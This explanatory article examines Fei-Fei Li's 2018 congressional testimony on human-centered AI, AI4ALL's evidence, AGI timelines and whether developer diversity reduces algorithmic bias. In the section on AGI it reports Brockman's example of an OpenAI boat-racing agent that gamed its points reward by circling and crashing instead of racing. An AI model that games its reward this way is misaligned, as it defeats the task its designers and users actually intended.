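# Fei-Fei Li's June 2018 testimony to the House Science Committee and AI4ALL

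## The hearing, its witnesses and AI4ALL in 2018

On 26 June 2018, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li testified about artificial intelligence (AI) before two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives. She spoke as co-founder and chair of AI4ALL, a nonprofit that introduced high school students from under-represented groups to AI research in university labs. She described what she calls human-centered AI, which takes more inspiration from human intelligence, enhances people instead of replacing them, and has developers who consider its effects on people. She also called for more diversity among the people who build AI and for public investment in research and education.

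The Subcommittee on Research and Technology and the Subcommittee on Energy jointly held the hearing, titled "Artificial Intelligence—With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility". Barbara Comstock of Virginia and later Randy Weber of Texas chaired the session, which lasted a little under two hours. The *Hearing Charter* (2018), a short memo by staff of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, gives the hearing's purpose as understanding the state of the technology and the difference between narrow and general intelligence, and examining research towards general intelligence and its implications.

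Narrow AI does one specific task, such as recognising faces. Comstock's example was a machine that excels at poker but cannot parallel park a car. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or exceed people across most tasks. In 2018 OpenAI defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much of the narrow AI that members had in mind, from Siri to Google Translate, used machine learning. In *House Science Committee Testimony*, Li defined machine learning as a family of techniques that use statistical modelling to learn from data. A system that learns from data can also learn the gaps and prejudices in it. This leads to algorithmic bias, meaning systematically worse or less fair results for some groups of people. Li's example was face recognition software that worked better on white male faces than on darker-skinned or female ones.

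The committee invited four witnesses and heard three. Li testified, as did Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, and Greg Brockman, co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company. Jaime Carbonell, who directed the Language Technologies Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, missed the hearing because of a medical emergency, and the committee printed his statement in an appendix.

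Persons and Brockman disagreed about how soon AGI might arrive, according to the printed record of the hearing, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Persons thought it unlikely for decades, if it came at all. Brockman replied that the computing power behind the largest AI training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase, and that he expected this to continue for another five years. He said nobody could confidently rule out AGI arriving soon, though he did not predict that it would.

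Li kept out of this argument. Neither of her prepared statements uses the term AGI, which is a little odd given that AGI was a main subject of the hearing. When Comstock later asked her in writing how best to advance it, Li cautioned in her reply, which is in the committee's record, against making AGI the focus at all. She wrote that researchers had little consensus on whether the distinction between AGI and AI was necessary or even made sense, and that AI was already affecting finance, criminal justice and healthcare.

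That reply comes from the last of three texts Li contributed. Her written testimony, submitted before the hearing, contains most of her statistics and examples. Her oral statement is the five-minute version she read aloud, and it contains no percentages. Her post-hearing answers, on pages 105 to 109 of the record, respond to written questions from Comstock, Neal Dunn and Jacky Rosen. Two of the four figures discussed below come from the live questioning after her oral statement, where she improvised.

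### Why the committee invited Li

Li grew up in Chengdu, China, and came to the United States as a teenager. She studied physics at Princeton and earned a doctorate in electrical engineering at the California Institute of Technology. She is best known for ImageNet, an image database that launched in 2009 and was used to teach computers to recognise everyday objects, according to Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li*. It let researchers train and compare their systems on the same large set of pictures. At the hearing, Brockman cited her work in image recognition as part of the evidence that neural networks, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI, could match a surprising amount of human ability.

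Li directed Stanford's AI Lab from 2013 to 2018, according to the Stanford Sustainability Forum's *Fei-Fei Li* (2026), and she now also runs World Labs, a spatial intelligence company. In June 2018 she was on leave from Stanford and working as chief scientist of AI at Google Cloud, a post Comstock mentioned when introducing her.

As Li remembers it, none of this was the main reason for the invitation. In *Pins and Needles in D.C.*, the opening chapter of her 2023 Macmillan memoir, she writes that the panel cited her efforts to diversify the field as a key reason for its interest. She drafted much of the written testimony in a chair outside her mother's room in intensive care. Given the panel's interest in those efforts, AI4ALL was a large part of her qualification to testify, and its results deserve a closer look than a nonprofit's numbers usually get.

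### From one camp to six campuses

AI4ALL grew out of a summer camp that Li started at Stanford in 2015 with Olga Russakovsky, whose doctorate she had supervised, and Rick Sommer, who ran the university's pre-college summer programmes. They called it SAILORS, the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's Outreach Summer program. The camp was free, lasted two weeks and was for girls of about 15 who were about to enter tenth grade.

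The organisers, Vachovsky, Wu and colleagues, give the fullest account of the summer programme in *Towards More Gender Diversity in CS through an Artificial Intelligence Summer Program* (2016). Professors lectured in the mornings, and the girls spent two hours a day on research in groups of six. One group wrote code to detect from video whether a doctor had used the hand sanitiser before entering a hospital room. Another sorted tweets from Hurricane Sandy to find requests for food. The third learned to tell tumour samples from healthy ones by their gene activity, and the fourth programmed a small robot car to follow lines and find the shortest route. The idea was that girls who saw AI used for humanitarian purposes would be more likely to stay with the technical material. The programme also included sessions on teamwork, time management and how to respond to slights.

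In 2017, a second camp opened at the University of California, Berkeley, and the founders turned the project into a national nonprofit. AI4ALL's *Our Story* lists Melinda French Gates's firm Pivotal Ventures and Jensen and Lori Huang among the early funders (Jensen Huang heads the chipmaker Nvidia). Tess Posner became the first chief executive. Nextgov's *The Future of AI Depends on High-School Girls* (2018) reported a month before the hearing that she had previously led efforts to make the digital economy more diverse.

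For the summer of 2018, AI4ALL added Carnegie Mellon, Princeton, Boston University and Simon Fraser University in Canada, and announced that the expansion would reach more than 175 new students. When the first camp opened, with 30 girls at Stanford, AI4ALL (2018) expected 150 students in total at the other five campuses. Because four of the six sites were new, the graduates in the figures Li gave Congress had attended the camps at Stanford or Berkeley.

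### The figures Li gave Congress

Answering Comstock, Li said that AI4ALL had more than 100 alumni, and that their own outreach had "touched the lives" of more than 1,400 middle and high school students. The first figure is small but easy to believe, because the pilot took 24 girls and three summers of camps had followed or were under way. The second, about 14 students per graduate, is much less certain.

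AI4ALL's graduates, rather than AI4ALL itself, had taught these 1,400 people, at events and through their own projects, and "touched" could mean anything from a single afternoon to a long course. When AI4ALL announced the 2018 camps, its equivalent figure was 950, which covered kindergarten through twelfth grade and included general computer science as well as AI. One of the projects it gave as an example, a graduate's nonprofit called EduSTEM, worked with elementary school children. If the 1,400 came from the same tally, Li's description of middle and high school students learning about AI was somewhat too narrow.

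A third claim was also slightly overstated. Li told Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon that high school students from her lab had won a best-paper award at the country's best AI conferences. The award that AI4ALL publicised went to Amy Jin, a twelfth-grader, and came from a workshop on machine learning for health at NIPS 2017, a leading AI conference, rather than from the conference itself. That is still remarkable for a school student.

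In her written testimony, Li reported that 91% of graduates felt confident they would pursue a career in the field and that 97% felt part of a community in AI and computer science. She did not give the number of respondents, the date or the wording of the questions. After the hearing, she told Rosen that "our own polling" suggested a transformative effect on what students thought possible, and she strongly advised expanding the effort.

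The 91% figure measures attitude. In 2018 it could hardly have measured careers, because the girls from the first camp were only just finishing high school. A more serious problem is that the figure has no baseline. Students who apply to an AI camp, and whom the organisers pick partly for their enthusiasm about AI, will mostly say they want to work in AI, and many of the 91% might have said so on the first morning. The 97% figure is easier to attribute to the programme, since a few weeks in a lab with like-minded teenagers can plausibly create a sense of community, though it also lacked a comparison group.

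### The one published evaluation

For the 2015 pilot, at least, a starting point exists. Vachovsky and colleagues surveyed all 24 girls before and after the two weeks, asking them to answer on a scale from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive). These are the average answers:

| Question (shortened) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to have a career in AI | 3.50 | 4.08 |
| Likely to reach my dream computer science job | 3.33 | 3.83 |
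| I know girls I can comfortably ask for help | 3.08 | 3.92 |
| Likely to study AI | 3.79 | 4.25 |
| I can succeed in AI | 4.17 | 4.50 |
| Likely to major in computer science | 4.29 | 4.58 |
| I can succeed in computer science | 4.33 | 4.58 |
| Likely to have a career in computer science | 4.17 | 4.46 |
| I want to learn more about AI, and do research in it | 4.71 | 4.75 |
| I want to do research in computer science | 4.50 | 4.50 |

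The first eight rises were statistically significant, even after a correction for running ten tests at once. The last two rows showed no meaningful change. The girls also did better on three of five technical questions, and more of them could name a role model in AI. A broader questionnaire on attitudes to subjects such as maths, science and engineering found no significant change on any of its 11 measures, perhaps because the scores started too high to rise.

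The largest gain was in knowing other girls to ask for help, which supports the general point behind Li's 97% figure. The answers about careers give weaker support to her 91% figure. The girls' average for a career in computer science rose from 4.17 to 4.46, so most of their confidence predated the camp. The camp seems to have had more effect on their answers about a career in AI, where the average rose by slightly more than half a point.

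A before-and-after survey can show that the girls' answers changed, but not why. The girls put their names on the forms, and the staff had discussed some of the programme's goals with them, so a wish to please may account for part of the rise. Li, Russakovsky and Sommer, who organised the programme, also co-wrote the paper evaluating it. The survey ended when the programme did, so it could not show whether the confidence lasted until college applications, which the team said it hoped to study later.

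The camp had 213 applications for its 24 places, and the organisers selected students based on maths and science grades, leadership, teacher recommendations and enthusiasm for AI. Every girl they admitted already had some programming experience. According to the paper, the pilot reached no low-income, African American or Latino students, so the only published evaluation of the first camp provides little evidence about these groups. By 2018, Li included them among the groups she described AI4ALL as serving.

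The organisers could easily have run a better test by asking the 189 girls they turned away what they were studying a few years later, and comparing their answers with those of the 24 who attended. The strongest applicants got the places, so the comparison would have been imperfect, but it would have given at least a rough idea of what the camp added, and a better one than any exit survey. The existing evidence supports the claim that two weeks at Stanford made some keen and well-prepared girls more confident and better connected. It does not show that the programme changed who goes into AI, which Li's larger argument depends on.

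### How the press told it

Coverage at the time was thin. IPWatchdog, a site about patents and intellectual property, published a long report two days after the hearing. It described Li's answers on education and nursing but gave more space to the dispute over the pace of AGI and to competition with China, and it did not use the phrase "human-centered". It also placed her job at Google Cloud before the founding of AI4ALL, though she still held it. AI4ALL's *Fei-Fei Li speaks about AI on Capitol Hill*, posted on the day of the hearing, listed Carbonell among those who provided testimony, though he provided only a written statement.

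Jessi Hempel's profile of Li in Wired that November brought the hearing to a wider public and emphasized her warnings of danger. In her memoir, Li instead recalls arriving amid a public backlash against technology companies to "preach a message of human-centered optimism". Her oral statement partly supports both accounts. She told the members that AI would make life better with proper guidance, but that without it, AI stood to widen the wealth divide and reinforce biases "we've spent generations trying to overcome".

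## Human-centered AI and its three pillars

Li's answer to these dangers was human-centered AI, which she divided into three "pillars". Each pairs a claim about the technology with advice on how to respond, and the claims and the advice have not held up equally well. Jerry McNerney of California asked her whether people in the field accepted her three conditions. In the transcript from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Li answers that she saw efforts on all of them, and mentions research across disciplines, start-ups that make assistive technology, and dialogue about social impact. Almost any industry could point to similar efforts, so her answer leaves open what each pillar would require.

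### Pillar one: the man on the horse

The first pillar is "AI must be more inspired by human intelligence". Much of AI's success up to 2018 came from supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from examples that people have labelled. Li thought this approach had limits. She gave the example of an image-captioning program from her own lab that described a photo as "a man riding a horse", although both the man and the horse were statues. She called machine perception shallow. She wrote that algorithms were bad at extrapolating from a few examples, tended to miss the big picture when information was disorganised, and had no capacity for context or emotion. She proposed closer collaboration with neuroscience, cognitive science and the behavioural sciences.

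Brockman's written statement to the committee seems to contradict her. He wrote that software categorised 75% of images correctly on a standard benchmark in 2011 and about 98% in 2017, compared with about 95% for people. Both witnesses could be right, because choosing a label for a picture is a much narrower skill than noticing what is odd about it. Carbonell described a similar gap. He wrote that someone who can drive a car can usually drive a van after a few awkward moments, but self-driving software would misjudge distances in a small truck because the camera sat higher, and engineers would have to retrain it from scratch.

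Li's point about learning from few examples now looks out of date, at least for abstract puzzles. In the ARC-AGI-2 test, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3 model. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Such a model has already trained on far more text than anyone could read, so it hardly learns from little in the way a child does, but on this test it shows the talent for extrapolating that Li wrote algorithms lacked.

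Her complaint about shallow perception has held up better. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) lists simple tasks on which people outperformed vision-language models, which process both images and text. The models had trouble telling whether two circles overlap. When counting the legs on a three-legged chicken, they could rely on learned facts about chickens instead of the image. The mistake about the statues was similar, because the usual meaning of the picture also overrode its details. The paper attributes part of the problem to the way engineers join a vision network to a language network and train the pair on matched images and text. If a concept is missing from that data, the combined model can fail to recognise it even though each network has already learned it. The failures it cites date from 2022 to 2025, though, and the best models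 of late 2026 may well do better.

Li has since moved the argument from captions to spatial understanding. In her essay *From Words to Worlds* (2025), she wrote that leading models rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size. In a Hoover Institution interview, transcribed by the Chinese site 虎嗅网 as *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026), she argues that language models handle only one-dimensional text, while people perceive, plan and act in three dimensions. She also argues that intelligence began with trilobites sensing light, long before language. She is not a neutral judge, because her company, World Labs, builds models of three-dimensional worlds. In September 2026, the chipmaker AMD announced that it would buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion in shares.

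Some evidence also goes against her argument. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks, and reported in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That success rate is too low for a hospital, but language models seem to get further in the physical world than her argument implies.

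The remedy in pillar one is harder to defend than the diagnosis. Li's best evidence was historical. She told Comstock after the hearing that deep learning owed a lot to Nobel-winning research on the mammalian visual cortex in the 1960s. Brockman, too, expected useful insights from outside machine learning. But most of the progress since then seems to have come from larger neural networks, more data and more computing power, which is roughly what Brockman was describing. If a captioning program today mentions that the rider is made of bronze, that is probably because it was trained on many captions about statues.

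### Pillar two: the nurse and the toll collector

Li introduced the second pillar, "AI should strive to enhance us, not replace us", with a figure she called alarming, the consulting firm McKinsey's estimate that existing technology could in theory automate half of all current work activities. Because the estimate counts activities, it could mean half of every job or the whole of half the jobs, with very different consequences for workers. Li told Dana Rohrabacher of California that people should look at the tasks within a job and not only at the job as a whole.

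She gave the example of intensive-care nurses, who she said did hundreds of different tasks in a single shift. One of these was charting, or typing up patient records, which took time away from patients. A voice assistant could help with charting, but she found it very hard to imagine technology replacing the whole profession.

Her written testimony has a second hospital example, the problem that one group at the 2015 camp had worked on. Infections that patients catch in hospital killed more than 90,000 people a year, she wrote, often because of simple human error, and her Stanford colleagues were exploring smart sensors that tracked hand hygiene automatically. (She also wrote that this was many times the number of traffic deaths. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2017, so it was more like two and a half times.)

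Both examples leave out the employer. Suppose twelve nurses on a ward each spend a quarter of their shift charting, and a voice assistant takes over all of it. The ward gains the equivalent of three nurses. With the same software, the hospital can use those hours for bedside care or leave the next three vacancies unfilled. Managers could also use the hygiene sensors to remind a tired nurse to wash her hands or to build a disciplinary file on her.

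Persons gave the committee a clearer example of a machine replacing workers, apparently without meaning to. He said electronic tolls had reduced the need for toll collectors and freed them to do other things. But a toll collector has one main task, so a machine that takes it over has replaced the collector, whatever its designers intended. Rohrabacher was worried about such workers. After hearing about the nurse, he still said he would hate to see lower-skilled workers lose their jobs while a small group "keep their jobs and keep the money".

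Li wanted machines to take on dangerous work such as firefighting and search and rescue, so she did not oppose all replacement of people. Under her third pillar, she even expected licensing to cover technology that performs medical and legal tasks "without human involvement", which is hard to reconcile with her second pillar.

Later labour data suggest that her distinction is real but that designers have limited control over it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, a large US payroll company. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. The fall came mainly in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to augment their own work.

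Li could fairly take this as support, but the researchers sorted the occupations by how people used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose chatbot. The same product counted as automation in one occupation and augmentation in another, so its design can hardly explain the difference.

Employers can also replace people without dismissing anyone. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The gap came from hires that companies never made, and AI is only a possible cause. If AI is the cause, most of the workers who still have jobs could truthfully say that it had enhanced them.

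Li still holds to this pillar. In an interview that the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 published as *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026), she asked people to stop using the word "replace" about AI and said she at least hoped it would enhance people. In 虎嗅网's transcript, she said that a rapid rise in productivity does not by itself spread wealth and opportunity. That remark is more useful, because changing the vocabulary does not determine who benefits from the hours a tool saves.

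### Pillar three: who decides what is ethical

Li's third pillar is that "AI must be guided by a concern for its human impact." Almost anyone in the industry could agree with that, but Li listed specific concerns and proposals under it. She asked for fairness and for interpretability, meaning a system's capacity to explain its reasoning, because AI was starting to play a part in parole hearings and loan applications. She expected privacy and security problems, since AI learns from personal records. She also wanted retraining for workers, licensing for AI that does regulated work, and new laws to settle who is accountable for what AI does.

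Two of these go beyond a general call for ethics because someone could check whether a company meets them. A parole board could refuse to use software that cannot explain its results, and a medical regulator could refuse to license a diagnostic program that performs badly in a trial. Li did not say how good an explanation has to be or which body would issue the licences, but a legislator could start from these two ideas. She presents fairness, privacy and accountability as challenges to address and sets no threshold for any of them.

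Bonamici asked how the laws Li had mentioned that codify ethics would work, who would determine what is ethical, and whether industry and government would set the standards together. Li replied that ethical guidelines were critical and that government, academia and industry would have to take part in the dialogue, both jointly and separately. Bonamici asked whether anyone was convening it. Li mentioned the principles that companies had begun to publish and the seminars, symposiums and classes at universities, and said she hoped that government would join in. When Elizabeth Esty of Connecticut asked about centres for AI ethics like those for bioethics, Li said she did not know if there was a single recipe.

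So her answer to the question of who decides was, more or less, everyone, which in practice leaves the decision with whoever builds or buys the system. But Bonamici's time was running out, and a five-minute exchange is too short to design a regulator. Persons was more concrete. He suggested standards for explainability, "regulatory sandboxes" in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, and comparisons between AI and current practice. One expert his office had consulted also warned that a risk score that takes race, class or gender into account might violate a defendant's constitutional rights to equal protection and due process, which courts already have standards for judging.

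Military AI is a harder test of the third pillar, concern for human impact. In 2018 Li said that weaponised AI went against her principles. She now says that war has always used the latest tools and will use AI too, as Gioino (2026) reports in *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles*. Her prediction does not by itself imply approval. A person guided by concern for human impact could refuse military work or take it on to defend a country, and the pillar does not help in choosing between them.

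### AGI: Brockman, Persons and Li

Concern for human impact could also include the impact of machines more capable than people. Brockman made this his subject.

He argued that computing power was growing and that data was becoming less of a constraint, because models could learn from unlabelled books or simulations. He saw speed as the core danger of AGI, because people could end up in a bad situation before they realised where they were heading.

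He also gave an example of how a capable system can go wrong. OpenAI once trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over instead of racing, while catching fire and crashing into other boats. His main recommendation was that governments measure AI progress so that forecasts could replace intuition. He told McNerney that this didn't require a new agency and suggested public competitions and standard test environments.

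Persons said that mimicking human intelligence was much harder than people assumed, because nobody had really defined or understood intelligence. The field's history supported his doubts, since its founders, according to Carbonell, were convinced in 1956 that computers would soon reproduce human thought. But the age of his evidence weakened his case. The GAO had relied heavily on 21 experts who met in July 2017, and Bill Foster of Illinois remarked that year-old opinions were already a little dated.

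Li's caution against making AGI the focus does not depend on when AGI might arrive. The best argument for it is that legislators can do little about something researchers cannot define, while banks and courts that use biased software are harming people now. She also thought that fears of AI as an existential threat got too much weight compared with its effects on how people work and live. At the hearing, she used the phrase "doomsday scenario" to describe a lack of diversity in the field.

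Brockman addressed this in his written statement. Bias and privacy need serious attention, he wrote, but they are easier to act on because they concern existing systems, and companies have the most incentive to fix them. OpenAI focused on AGI partly because others neglected it. Li's argument is strongest if attention to one kind of risk takes attention away from the other, which can happen in a two-hour hearing. But people would also want the interpretability she sought for parole hearings before they trusted a much more capable system.

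The argument over existential risk has since become angrier. In *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕*, a Chinese report on a Bloomberg interview with Li, 小小 (2026) writes that AI companies now warn of human extinction while speeding up work on stronger models. Li said in the interview that Silicon Valley should reflect on its own part in the public's fear. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher whose doctorate Li supervised, goes further in an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, by applying the phrase to the people who run the companies. Brockman's 2018 list of dangers could include this one, since it covered malicious people as well as machines with badly specified goals.

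Eight years later, Persons's estimate looks too slow and Brockman's refusal to rule out AGI looks justified, though not quite for the reason he gave. AI improved enormously, but training compute grew more slowly than he said. The doubling every three and a half months that he cited means growth of almost elevenfold a year. *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024) found less than half that rate. Over the five years he had in mind, compute would grow by a factor of about 145,000 at his rate, compared with roughly 1,000 to 3,000 at theirs.

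Forecasts in late 2026 still disagree. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked an outside panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predictions) said 2047.

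The later dates deserve more suspicion. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that superforecasters and the public made the largest errors, while AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Li's doubts about the term AGI have held up, because these groups are predicting different milestones and neither matches OpenAI's 2018 definition. But the different milestones explain only part of the two-decade gap, and anyone who took her caution as a reason to set the subject aside would now have much less time to prepare.

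## Diversity among developers as a remedy for bias

Elizabeth Esty of Connecticut feared that AI built from a narrow set of life experiences would give narrow results, and she cited Lehman Brothers, the bank that collapsed in 2008, as an example of what happens without diversity. According to the transcript from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Li replied that if people woke up in 20 years to a lack of diversity among the leaders and practitioners of technology, "that would be my doomsday scenario". She was picking up a word from earlier in the session, when Marc Veasey of Texas had asked about doomsday-like predictions for AI.

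Li gave Esty three reasons for diversity among AI developers. AI could create jobs, and people of every background should be able to take them. A broader range of talent would make the field more inventive. And without wide representation, developers could build unfair systems, such as face recognition that works best on white men or software that makes biased loan decisions.

The arguments about jobs and talent would hold even if every algorithm were fair. After the hearing, Li wrote that the country could not risk turning away qualified people, which seems right and needs little proof. Her written testimony also cited research by McKinsey and Credit Suisse on how diversity improves performance at work, and the McKinsey research has not held up well. In 2024 the accounting researchers Jeremiah Green and John Hand tried to reproduce McKinsey's results with companies in the S&P 500 and found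 no significant link between the ethnic diversity of executives and financial performance. They also pointed out that McKinsey had measured performance over the years before it measured diversity, so the success might have come first. McKinsey stands by its research, but even if it is right, a company's financial performance does not show whether its products are biased.

The argument about bias is more ambitious, because it depends on a chain of claims:

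1. AI systems treat some groups of people worse than others.
2. A lack of diversity among developers is one of the main causes.
3. Early education, such as AI4ALL's camps, changes who becomes a developer.

If all of these are true, paying for such education should make AI fairer. Li therefore asked for public funding for education and diversity outreach, with an emphasis on AI, "starting as early as possible".

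### Accuracy gaps, then and now

There was already good evidence of unequal treatment in 2018. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that classify people in photos as male or female. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. *Gender Shades* also suggests how developers could miss this. In two existing collections of face photos, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so a system could score well on either while misclassifying a third of darker-skinned women.

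Li's example of biased face recognition probably came from this study, although the study was about guessing someone's sex rather than identifying them. Identification errors can do more damage, because a false match can make an innocent person a suspect.

Those errors are still very uneven. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, searches a database for people who are not in it and counts how often an algorithm wrongly reports a match. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) includes an example in which East Asian women produced about 200 times as many false matches as Eastern European women. In another example, West African women produced about 19 times as many. The database held over three times as many East Asian as Eastern European women, which creates more chances for a mistake, but not nearly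 enough to explain a 200-fold difference. It held fewer than half as many West African women.

NIST also gives an example where the rate was at most three times that for Eastern European women. So a large gap is not inevitable, and a buyer who reads the results can avoid the worst products. But progress is uneven. Singal (2026) found in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that gaps also remained in NIST's latest tests of whether two photos show the same person.

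Police have used systems with gaps of this size. In the United Kingdom, the National Physical Laboratory tested the software that searches the police national database. At a lower accuracy setting, the false alarm rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The Home Office has since bought a replacement that it says has "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

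The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine people wrongly arrested in the United States after a false face match as of March 2026. One of them, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant when she was held for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant.

### Does it matter who writes the code?

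Li told the subcommittees that a lack of diversity among developers would be among the "primary causes" of bias. This claim is the weakest part of her argument, at least as she worded it.

Suppose a team of men and women from five continents trains a face matcher on an archive in which 85% of the people have lighter skin. The matcher fails on 1% of lighter-skinned people and 20% of darker-skinned people. The team tests it on photos from the same archive, sees an overall error rate of just under 4%, and ships it. A second team, made up of six white men, starts with the same archive but calculates the error rate for each group separately, notices the 20%, and collects more photos of darker-skinned people, so its product ends up fairer than the first team's.

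Diversity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Li could accept this and still reply that a diverse team is more likely to think of checking each group. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how people behave and has to be tested.

In 2018 Jacky Rosen of Nevada asked all four witnesses in writing whether the shortage of women and minorities in the field could contribute to bias. Their answers, which the U.S. Congress printed, were mostly guesses. Li recommended better ways of organising data and, equally important in her view, a workforce that reflects the world. Brockman answered yes, although most of his practical suggestions were about data. He wanted developers to test for bias at every stage, and thought governments might create datasets that represent their whole populations. Persons wrote that the GAO had not looked at the question directly for AI, but pointed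 to research suggesting that diverse groups make better decisions.

Carbonell thought underrepresentation was "not the central problem", because the bias comes from the training data and not directly from a researcher's race or gender. But he said researchers' backgrounds influence which problems they choose to study, so problems that matter to minorities may go unstudied. He called that "a real bias" and thought a more balanced field would largely overcome it.

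Two years later, a field experiment tested part of this disagreement. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, gave about 400 machine learning engineers the same job, to write a program that predicts people's maths skills from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. Most of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups:

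- One group got training data with a realistic flaw: the people in it were not a representative sample.
- One group got representative data.
- One group got the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- One group got the flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting for unrepresentative samples.

The programs then made 8.2 million predictions about 20,000 new people whose real test scores the researchers knew. The researchers also gave the programs pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender, to see whether the predictions differed.

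Most of the bias came from the flawed data. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, minority engineers, or engineers who showed less implicit bias on a psychological test wrote less biased code. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. The guide helped engineers who understood it, but most did not, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

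These findings largely support Carbonell. One result also favoured mixed teams. Engineers from the same demographic group, and men in particular, tended to make similar errors, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman improved accuracy more than averaging those of two men. If two programs are each typically off by 10 points and their errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is typically off by 10 × √((1 + *r*)/2) points. That is about 7 points if the errors are unrelated and about 9.5 if the correlation is 0.8. But averaging doesn't remove errors that the programs share, so if both underrate women by five points, their average will too.

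*Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms* (Klein, 2020), an MIT summary of the research, concludes that both biased data and biased programmers affected the outcomes. Klein attributes this to data, effort and incentives reinforcing each other. About a third of the benefit of better data arose because engineers who had it worked harder. This finding concerns programmers' effort and would not help a recruiter decide whom to hire.

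The experiment does not settle the matter. Only about 5% of the engineers, around 20 people, were Black or Latino, so it could easily have missed a difference in their code. More importantly, the researchers chose the problem and supplied the data. In a real company, developers decide what to build, which data to collect and whether to check the results for each group. Carbonell and Li both expected background to matter in these decisions.

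*Gender Shades* is some evidence that diversity among developers helps remedy bias. Joy Buolamwini, who is Black, became interested in the subject after face detection software failed to find her face. A white researcher could have run the same study, but would have been less likely to notice the problem.

Face recognition also shows how hard it is to separate the effect of who the developers are from the effect of the data they use. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists a group's underrepresentation in the training photos as one possible cause of extra false matches, while bad lighting and badly adjusted cameras cause missed matches. NIST's large 2019 study found that some algorithms developed in Asia did not have the usual large gap in false matches between Asian and white faces. Their developers had probably trained them on more Asian faces. If so, the data was the direct cause, but the data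 available to developers depended on where they worked.

A more defensible version of Li's claim is that skewed data causes most bias and that a more diverse field will find that bias sooner. This version still supports recruiting more widely, but to a legislator with a limited budget, it makes mandatory testing by group look like the quicker remedy, because testing would also work for the six white men.

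### The objection from AI Now

Li's written testimony praised the AI Now Institute, then a research centre at New York University, for its leadership on ethics. In April 2019 three of its researchers, Sarah Myers West, Meredith Whittaker and Kate Crawford, criticised the kind of remedy she had proposed. In *Discriminating Systems* they argued that decades of attention to the "pipeline" from school to industry had produced no substantial progress, because it left harassment, unfair pay and the distribution of power in workplaces unchanged. They cited figures putting women at 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google.

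Li wrote that women in technology felt stalled, faced persistent bias and were more likely to leave, and that the industry should start with its hiring practices. But she asked Congress to fund education and outreach.

One reply to AI Now is that the number of women in a field is the number who enter multiplied by the share who stay. If 100 women enter and half of them leave, 50 remain. Either doubling the number who enter or persuading everyone to stay would leave 100. A company with a good culture would still have no women if none applied.

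That reply does not address power within companies, however. Timnit Gebru, Buolamwini's co-author and Li's former doctoral student, later co-led Google's ethical AI team. She left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In either case, Google had hired the kind of person Li wanted in the field, but managers still had final authority over her work.

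Customers also influence whether biased systems are used. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British police forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. A more diverse team of programmers could probably have done little about that.

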